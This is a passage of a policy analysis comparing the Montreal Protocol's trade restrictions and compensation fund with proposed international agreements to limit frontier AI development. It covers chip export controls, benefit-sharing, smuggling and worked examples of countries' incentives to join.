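| After a breach | Help, a caution or suspension of rights | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotage or military action |
| Leaving | Possible after four years | Possible with a year's notice, but the country must give up its chip clusters |

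The draft relies almost entirely on exclusion rather than payment. It sets members' contributions using the UN scale of assessments, as the Multilateral Fund does, but the money pays for the agency and its inspectors. Members can also fund safety research and help one another use safe AI, but they don't have to.

Developing countries would have less control over an AI agreement under this draft than they have over the ozone treaty. The draft's council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for members elected by region. Ten members are enough to hold a meeting and most decisions need a simple majority, so if only ten attended, six could tighten the limits for everyone.

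The exit terms are harsh because a country could otherwise join, buy chips as a member and leave with them. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), no country has withdrawn from the Montreal Protocol, so its milder exit terms have never been tested.

In the later version, the council starts with only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two governments would therefore need others to join. Scher and colleagues suggest offering those countries security and access to AI infrastructure, though they don't work out how much, and using economic sanctions where that isn't enough.

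### Refusing to sell chips

The commentary on the draft calls the ability to own and make chips a "positive incentive" to join. Whether this counts as a side payment depends on what the country had before. If it could already buy chips freely, the treaty would only let it keep what it had, and joining could still leave it worse off than with no treaty. But if other governments were already refusing to sell it chips, access would be a gain.

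Some countries are in the second position. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, mainly to limit China's access. It later wrote a broader rule, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as dividing the world into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes got no chips, and a large group fell in between. The Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect in May 2025. One government decided which countries to exclude and could change the terms at any time.

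In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes turning such controls into a treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would set safety rules and check whether countries followed them. Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that passed. A country that failed could regain access by returning to compliance, which makes the proposal more like the ozone treaty's exemption for non-parties that comply than the American controls are.

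Belfield argues that withholding chips would work because they are hard to stockpile. New generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months. The agreement would also need only a few active members, since the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects objections from countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips but have no effective rules for advanced AI.

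The proposal would start with a register of chips, then add audits and on-chip security features, and only later withhold chips from countries outside the system. That order makes sense because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the on-chip tools such plans rely on are not yet good enough.

### Refusing to buy AI products

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), an earlier proposal, also covers imports. It calls for an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies, for having adequate AI rules and enforcing them. Certified countries would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries and could also refuse to sell those countries chips and models.

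Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of the certificate, so a government that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would risk losing its own. The ozone treaty similarly required every party to apply its trade bans. Normally, countries have to agree to punish an outsider, and each would rather leave it to the others. This rule would make punishment the default unless countries agreed otherwise. But such an agreement would be harder to start, and if a few large markets left, others could drop the restrictions too.

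The import rule would cover goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. It is much like the ban on goods made using CFCs that the ozone treaty's parties gave up, and it would run into the same problem, since a car looks the same whether or not its designers used an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods.

They also offer poorer countries help. If a country could not afford its own AI regulator, the organisation would monitor its companies for it, though the country would still have to impose any penalties. Aviation offers a precedent, since experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan to train people after an international safety audit of the country in 2016. The organisation's board would include leading AI countries and others, along with technical experts and civil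 society groups.

### Offering both

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) is the proposal that best matches the ozone bargain. Members would commit to regulating advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping outsiders from undermining either effort. O'Keefe says that sharing benefits would compensate countries for the burdens of the other two commitments. Members would negotiate common standards and write them into their own laws. A country that broke the standards could be expelled, which would cut it off from advanced chips and software.

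O'Keefe bases this on nuclear agreements, not the ozone treaty. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher similarly says that most countries gave up nuclear weapons and got access to nuclear power as a kind of compensation. Scher also mentions the Montreal Protocol as a precedent.

Others who cite the Protocol tend to focus on one of its instruments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the Protocol's financial help and technology transfer. Schwab, in a comment on an online forum, cites the trade measures and suggests making it costly to stay out of an AI treaty, for example through conditions on market access.

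### What could a country claim?

If an AI fund paid incremental costs, as the Multilateral Fund does, some would be easy to calculate, because a country could submit bills for inspections, secure buildings and a new regulator.

Lost revenue is harder to assess. Suppose a data centre owner loses a $30 million contract because the customer's training run is now illegal, then rents the same chips to a hospital group for $22 million. The incremental cost is $8 million, but the owner has an incentive to claim $30 million.

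Forgone development is harder still, because a government could say that without the treaty it would have had a leading AI company within ten years, and nobody could prove otherwise. The ozone fund faces a smaller version of this problem when it has to guess whether a factory would have replaced its machinery anyway. An AI fund would probably have to exclude such claims or settle them by bargaining. O'Keefe concedes that we are far from knowing what a fair and attractive scheme would look like, and wants the countries receiving the benefits to lead the design of it.

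### Money, computing power or access to models

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three ways to share the benefits of AI. Rich countries could provide resources for building AI, such as chips and training for engineers. They could also give access to finished models, or share some of the money made from AI. They could offer any of these only to countries that join a safety agreement.

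O'Keefe's list is similar but also includes computing power reserved for running models and help adapting them to local needs. O'Keefe warns that a country might break the agreement and keep what it had received. This is a serious problem if donors send chips or copies of models, but if the country uses a model over the internet, the company running it can cut off access the same day.

The ability to withdraw benefits protects the donor but makes the recipient more vulnerable. A health ministry might build its services around a foreign model, then lose it when the donor withdraws access over an unrelated trade dispute. Dennis and colleagues warn that broken promises could leave a country more dependent than before, and that donors could use the benefits to force other concessions. The clause agreed in London gives recipients under the ozone treaty some protection if the money falls short,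 and an AI treaty could include a similar clause for promised computing power or model access that never arrives.

The type of payment could also affect the race to build more powerful AI. A country that expects a share of the benefits has less reason to compete for them. But Dennis and colleagues note that sharing the technology itself could bring a country closer to the leaders and tempt it to join a race it would otherwise stay out of. Money and access to finished models seem less likely to do this than chips or training methods.

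Chips are also expensive. The ozone fund's record budget of $965 million for 2024–26 would buy about 31,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Belfield suggests that the largest training runs of 2030 could need tens of millions of chips as powerful as the H100. A fund that size could help many countries use AI, but it could not buy enough chips to put even one of them among the leaders in AI development.

### Where the money could come from

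The ozone fund relies on government contributions. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes another source of money. A regulator would cap the computing power available for high-stakes training runs and auction permits to use it. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits. In a made-up example, a careful developer might need 80 permits for a run that uses 100 units of computing power, while a careless one might need 150. At $1 million a permit, the careless developer would pay $70 million more.

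Some of the revenue would pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. Christoph does not propose cutting off countries that stay out, and developers would face the penalties for breaking the rules. The scheme fits poorly with a strict treaty, because it raises money from the large training runs that the treaty would ban.

A tax on using AI would avoid that problem, since the treaty draft lets people keep using existing models. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxes based on use that would benefit both countries that have advanced chips and countries that rent them. Without such taxes, the few rich countries that host the chips and the companies will be best placed to tax them.

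Several other proposals are closer to aid than to side payments, because they don't ask the recipient to accept limits in return. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that development banks and donors help fund computing power in poorer countries. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) mentions UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for a global AI fund, and a proposed "Windfall Trust" that would spend part of the returns from advanced AI for everyone's benefit. A treaty could use such a fund to encourage countries to join by paying only members, but countries that already received the money unconditionally would see the new condition as a threat.

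| Proposal | What it pays | What it withholds | Who decides | Can a country lose access after a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Voluntary help | Chips and chipmaking machines | Fifteen-member council | Yes, including chips it already has |
| Scher and colleagues | Security and AI infrastructure | Chips and chipmaking machines | US and China at first | Yes, and it could face sanctions |
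| Belfield | Some shared benefits | Advanced chips | International agency checks compliance | Yes, until it complies again |
| Trager and colleagues | Monitoring and shared technology | AI imports and, optionally, chips | Board of leading AI countries and others | Yes, if it loses its certificate |
| O'Keefe | Model access, computing power, training or cash | Chips, cloud computing and risky models | Members negotiate standards | Yes, through expulsion |
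| Dennis and colleagues | Resources, model access or money | Only the benefits themselves | Left open | Yes, if donors attach conditions |
| Christoph | Auditors and testing facilities | Nothing | A regulator | No, penalties fall on developers |

### A middle-income country with data centres

Imagine a middle-income country that has no leading AI company but has data centres with 10,000 chips as powerful as H100s. Suppose an AI treaty uses the draft's rules and adds a fund like the Montreal Protocol's.

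If the country joins, it has 120 days to register its chip clusters and move them to declared sites. It must then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors monitor the sites continuously, and can demand access to a suspicious building within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

The ban on large training runs may matter little to a country that wasn't planning any. The draft also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model. This lower limit could matter more, because a company might want to exceed it to adapt a foreign model to local languages. The country's 10,000 chips would reach the limit in under six hours. Its universities would also need to stop or report research into more efficient ways of building AI.

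All this would require new laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that only two of the twenty, the European Union and South Korea, use a numerical threshold to decide which models their rules cover. The other eighteen would have to add one before they could enforce a limit on training.

If the country stays out, its data centres keep running at first, but it can't replace their chips. Suppose a quarter of the original chips wear out or become obsolete each year. The data centres earn $60 million a year in profit when fully equipped, so the country loses $15 million in the first year, $30 million in the second, and so on.

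In a hypothetical example, joining the agreement costs $40 million a year, half for inspections and regulation and half in lost business. The fund pays for the inspections and regulation.

| Cost to the country ($ million) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining without payment | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Joining with payment | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Staying out | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 150 |

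Over four years, the country is better off staying out unless somebody pays it to join. Over five years, it is better off joining even without payment, because joining costs $200 million and staying out costs $210 million. The costs of joining start immediately, but the chip ban takes years to have its full effect, so a government facing an election in two years might need the payment even though joining costs less over five.

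Members could make the ban costly sooner. Under the draft, people in a non-party could still rent chips in member countries and use those countries' models over the internet. The commentary suggests that members could stop both if necessary. If that cost the country another $10 million a year, staying out would cost it $190 million over four years, and the country would gain by joining even without a payment.

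But it would join only to avoid a larger loss. It would still be $160 million worse off than if there were no treaty, or $80 million worse off with the payment. To leave it no worse off, the fund would also have to cover the lost business.

The other proposals would change these sums. Trager and colleagues' monitoring service would reduce the cost of regulation. O'Keefe's plan would let the country ask for cheap access to models instead of cash, and that access might be worth more to its hospitals and schools than to its data-centre owners. Under Christoph's plan, the country could get money for auditors and lose nothing by staying out of an agreement.

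Staying out of the draft treaty could also be dangerous, whereas the worst penalty under the ozone treaty was a loss of trade. The draft allows members to sabotage or attack AI facilities, as a last resort, if they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. A country with 10,000 unmonitored chips would have to worry that others might suspect it of doing so.

Joining would also be hard to reverse. To leave, the country would have to surrender its clusters or let inspectors destroy them, and 10,000 H100s cost over $300 million at 2025 prices. If the donors stopped paying in the third year, the government could not simply go back to where it started, so it would have good reason to demand a guarantee of the money before joining, as developing countries did in London in 1990.

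## Where does the comparison between ozone and AI hold, and where does it fail?

AI chips are probably easier to withhold from a country than CFCs were, but finished AI models are much harder to withhold. Any AI agreement would also need the United States, which is trying to stay ahead of China rather than to slow down. These differences affect what countries could threaten with a trade ban and what a payment would have to cover.

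### Who makes the chips

Only about 15 companies made ozone-depleting chemicals when the ozone hole first caused concern, according to a count cited in the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). The supply of AI chips depends on even fewer. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced processors. TSMC relies on machines that only ASML of the Netherlands knows how to build. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

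China and India could make their own CFCs, so the ozone treaty's export ban did not worry them. China is finding it much harder to make its own AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2026. That is less than 4 per cent of the 23 million it estimates for Nvidia, and Huawei needed foreign parts to get that far. Its leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

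Other suppliers are growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's own processors doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. But Google is American too, so its growth does not help a country cut off by the United States. A longer ban is more of a worry, because a country that expects to be cut off for decades has a strong reason to build its own industry, even if that industry starts badly. The ozone treaty took more than twenty years to reach every country, and Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei runs only to 2030.

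### What a country could use instead

A factory that gave up CFCs could still sell refrigerators, because another chemical did the same job. If an AI agreement stopped large training runs, countries could keep using existing models, along with specialised ones that read X-rays or forecast the weather. For a hospital or a bank, those models may be a good substitute.

A government that wants abilities no existing model has would have no substitute, because the agreement would forbid those abilities. Limits on training might still push AI companies to find safer designs, just as chemical companies disclosed almost no alternatives in 1987 but found plenty once they had to. But chemists were looking for refrigerants that did less damage, while limits on training would also push AI companies to get more ability out of each permitted run, which would defeat the purpose of the limits.

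### Companies that would gain

No AI company is in quite the same position as DuPont and its American rivals. Those companies could sell new chemicals to their old customers, and the trade ban protected them from competitors who kept making CFCs.

Nvidia wants to sell more chips in more places. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues in written testimony to the US Senate that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). A limit on training would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's best products.

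Some companies might still profit from an agreement. Those that keep their models private would benefit if it stopped rivals from giving similar models away. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. They could charge more for it if chips became scarce. Nvidia has developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips, and inspectors would need something like it. These gains are speculative, though, and the same companies have a great deal to lose, because chips are worth less if their most profitable use is illegal.

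### Can members keep the benefits to themselves?

Members of the ozone treaty could not withhold the ozone layer's protection from countries that stayed out, so they withheld chemicals. An AI agreement would face the same problem, because if it worked it would make everybody safer, including countries that had not joined. Its members would have to withhold chips, models or both from those countries.

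Withholding models looks weak because anyone can download and run open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December 2026 by finding when a public closed model had first reached the best open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

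If members refused to let an outsider use their closed models, the outsider would lose about three months of progress. If the agreement then froze the members' models while the Chinese developer Moonshot kept working outside it, that gap could close. If China joined, new releases might stop, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

The true gap may be larger. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests may be the better guide to what an outsider would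 lack.

An outsider also needs chips to run a model it has downloaded. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). If each takes up half a byte, the model fills 1,500 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take 19 of them, and the treaty draft described earlier lets anyone keep only 16 without monitoring. However, Huawei's newest chip can carry 144 gigabytes and has about half an H100's computing power. Eleven of those would hold the model while counting as fewer than six H100s, well under the limit. A chip ban could therefore stop a country from offering such a model to millions of people, but not from running a few copies.

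Renting chips abroad is another way round a ban. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, mostly from domestic companies and chips rented over the internet. The United States moved to restrict these rentals in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply chips for data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the user is a qualifying American company. It is too early to know how well the rule works, but it means that members of an agreement could at least try to make remote access conditional too.

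### Smuggled chips

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged it, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, and wrote in his statement that no company can stop smuggling alone.

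He did not say how many chips were involved. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. The researchers guess that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the smuggling, but allow for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

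The detection rate determines how large a penalty has to be. In one reported case, chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million. To wipe out an expected profit of $53 million, the penalty has to satisfy:

chance of detection × penalty > $53 million

That means more than $212 million at a 25 per cent chance, more than $530 million at 10 per cent, and about $66 million at 80 per cent.

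Ozone inspectors had similar trouble with smuggled CFCs, but they also had a check that nobody could falsify, because illegal CFCs eventually show up in the air. Training a model leaves no such evidence in the atmosphere, and copying one leaves no trace at all. Chip shipments do leave some evidence in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

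A register of chips would also help. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Investigators are still looking into whether the rest went to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says he did not believe the company was diverting chips. Under a treaty with regular inspections, a shortfall of about 50,000 would have needed an explanation within months.

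Today's smuggling may also be a poor guide to smuggling under a treaty. Reselling restricted American chips is legal in China, so Chinese authorities have no reason to stop it. If China joined the treaty and accepted limits of its own, the American and Chinese governments would both be looking for missing chips. A country that stayed out would be as uncooperative as China is now.

### The governments that would have to lead

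A small group of rich countries pushed for limits on CFCs before most governments wanted them, but no comparable group of powerful states is pushing for limits on advanced AI.

The United States is willing to give up some trade in chips, but it is doing so to keep its lead. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, opened Huang's hearing by saying that "losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his own statement, Huang called winning the competition imperative. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November controls, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presented them as protecting national security while promoting the use of American technology around the world.

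This could change. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the same hearing that the country needs to rein in unlimited AI development, and promised to fight for that in the next Congress. The Reagan administration was divided over CFCs too. In China, Xi Jinping called for a global system of AI governance in a speech in July 2026, although that falls short of offering to stop training large models.

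American officials in the 1980s estimated that the benefits of cutting CFCs would exceed the costs even if no other country made cuts. There is no comparable estimate for AI that both sides of the argument accept, so a government that stopped AI development alone would be taking a large risk on a disputed forecast.

### One country outside

The ozone layer thins in proportion to total emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals. A country responsible for 4 per cent of the world's CFCs did roughly 4 per cent of the damage, so the treaty could succeed even if that country complied late. Russia stopped production five years late, and illegal CFC-11 emissions from China continued for years, but the ozone layer is still recovering.

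With AI, a small share of the world's chips may be enough to train a system that could cause a catastrophe. One per cent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, or 8,800 H100-equivalents, running at half speed would reach the treaty draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three days. If a system trained just above that limit could cause a catastrophe, an agreement covering 96 per cent of the world's chips would give very little protection.

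Nobody knows how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model, and the draft's limit is a cautious guess. If it takes a thousand times that limit, even all the chips Huawei produces in the year would need almost four weeks to do the training, assuming they could all work together on one run. Only a handful of countries could attempt that. The agreement would then need only those countries, rather than all 198 parties to the ozone treaty, so AI might be easier in this respect. This advantage shrinks as developers learn to train capable models with less computing.

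Some of the harm from AI could also build up gradually instead of coming in a single catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. More models like this mean more attacks, and an agreement that prevented half of those attacks would be worth having. The ozone treaty's slow growth is a reasonable precedent for harms of this kind, but a bad one for anyone who thinks the first mistake could leave no chance to recover.

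### The worked example with a weaker ban

In the earlier example, the country faced a net cost of 4, a payment of 2 and a possible trade loss of 3. With all 100 other countries inside, joining left it better off:

−4 + 2 + 3 = +1

Suppose that an AI agreement offers the same payment, but open-weight models, smuggling and home-made chips replace half of what members withhold. The trade at stake falls from 3 to 1.5:

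−4 + 2 + 1.5 = −0.5

Now the country stays out even when every other country has joined. Donors could make up the difference:

| Trade at stake | Payment | Gain if all others are inside | Others needed before joining pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | +1 | 84 |
| 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | Joining never pays |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | Joining only breaks even |
| 1.5 | 3 | +0.5 | 84 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | +1 | 67 |

Any payment above 2.5 makes joining worthwhile once all the other countries have joined. A payment of 3 brings the tipping point back to 84, and 3.5 restores the original gain of 1. A payment of 3.5 also lowers the tipping point below its original level, because a payment is worth the same to early members as to late ones. Donors would then be paying 75 per cent more per country than before.

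That might be affordable when a country mainly wants AI for its hospitals and businesses, but not when it expects powerful AI to give it a decisive military or economic lead. If a government values that lead at 50, it loses 50 more by joining, and the payment would have to exceed 52.5. Its rivals would have to provide the money, and a government that fears being overtaken might reasonably doubt that they would keep paying.

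The lead from staying out may also grow as others join. A country that kept making CFCs gained a little extra business from those that stopped, but the last country still training large models would have no competitors. Suppose this growing lead reduces the net benefit of joining by nothing when everyone is outside and by 4 when everyone else is inside. Without this reduction, the weaker ban raises the net benefit by only 3 over the same range, from −1.5 to +1.5. Each new member then makes joining less attractive to the rest, so the agreement has no tipping point.

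The two leading countries might escape this problem if neither could count on the other to stop alone. Suppose an agreement takes effect only once the United States and China have both ratified it. Each gives up a lead worth 50 but gains 60 from the removal of the other's threat, so both come out 10 ahead without any payment or ban. But if each thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other will secretly carry on, the expected benefit falls to 48, which is less than the 50 it gives up, and both would refuse. For these two countries, reliable inspection could therefore matter more than any help from a fund.

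### Would paying in AI spread the danger?

Compensating countries with chips, training or access to models could spread what the agreement is supposed to restrain. Suppose donors give a country 1,000 H100s to run medical software. A training run using those chips at half their peak speed could reach the draft's limit in about 23 days. The ozone fund's aid carried less of this risk, because a machine for making CFC-free foam did not help anyone produce CFCs.

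Paying in money avoids the problem only if the ban on selling chips works. Otherwise the government can spend the money on smuggled chips. If it has to buy from members, each purchase goes on the register and inspectors know where to look. So the ban would protect the payments from misuse, as well as penalizing countries that stay out.

Donors could also provide finished, narrow applications, such as software that finds tumours in scans or predicts floods. A country can't easily turn these into a general system. But they are worth less to it than a general model would be, and somebody has to decide which applications are safe. The ozone treaty's record on choosing safe substitutes is discouraging, since the parties later had to restrict the HCFCs and HFCs that replaced CFCs.

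Access over the internet is more flexible, because the donor can refuse dangerous requests as well as cut off a country that breaks the rules. But if a country can download a model three months behind the best one for free, it will not accept much of a burden in exchange for access to the best. Donors might do better to offer computing power, because many poorer countries don't have enough to run any large model for a whole population.

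People can use a general model to write software for attacks or to help with AI research even when it runs on somebody else's computers, so some risk remains. Donors would accept wider use of existing models in return for stopping the development of stronger ones. That seems a sensible trade if the main danger lies in future systems, but a much worse one if present models are already too dangerous to share.

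### Who would restrain the countries that control the supply?

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's customs-based estimates. The United States also controls much of the supply, so it is the country best able to shut others out. But it is also the country whose restraint the world most needs, and it would not be restrained by a threat to withhold its own chips from others.

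The ozone treaty's trade ban also posed little threat to the main producers, which were among its early members. The United States acted in its own interest, and the ban then helped to bring in other countries. An AI agreement could follow the same order, but the United States would have to choose to act first, and no trade ban can force it to.

Allies have some influence over the United States. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in theory withhold machines, processors and memory from American companies, but they rely on the United States for their defence, so it is hard to imagine them doing this against its wishes. They might more plausibly set conditions for helping it keep the technology from other countries. According to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), Congress is considering a ban on selling China a whole class of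 machines made by ASML, a Dutch company. Such a ban works far better with Dutch cooperation, and the Dutch could ask for limits on American training runs in return.

China is a harder case, because the United States has already carried out the threat to withhold chips. Withholding them gives China no reason to change its behaviour if it will be denied them whatever it does. American policy has also moved back and forth. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than any approved before (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). Less than a year later it was tightening the rules again. China has no assurance that accepting limits would get it chips, or that it would keep its access to them.

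The ozone treaty offered a clearer bargain. Its members had to cut their own use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and a country that complied could trade with them even if it had not joined. In his statement, Huang instead says America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. China would see an agreement built on that principle as a way to make the American lead permanent. A credible offer would have to include limits on American data centres and inspectors to check them.
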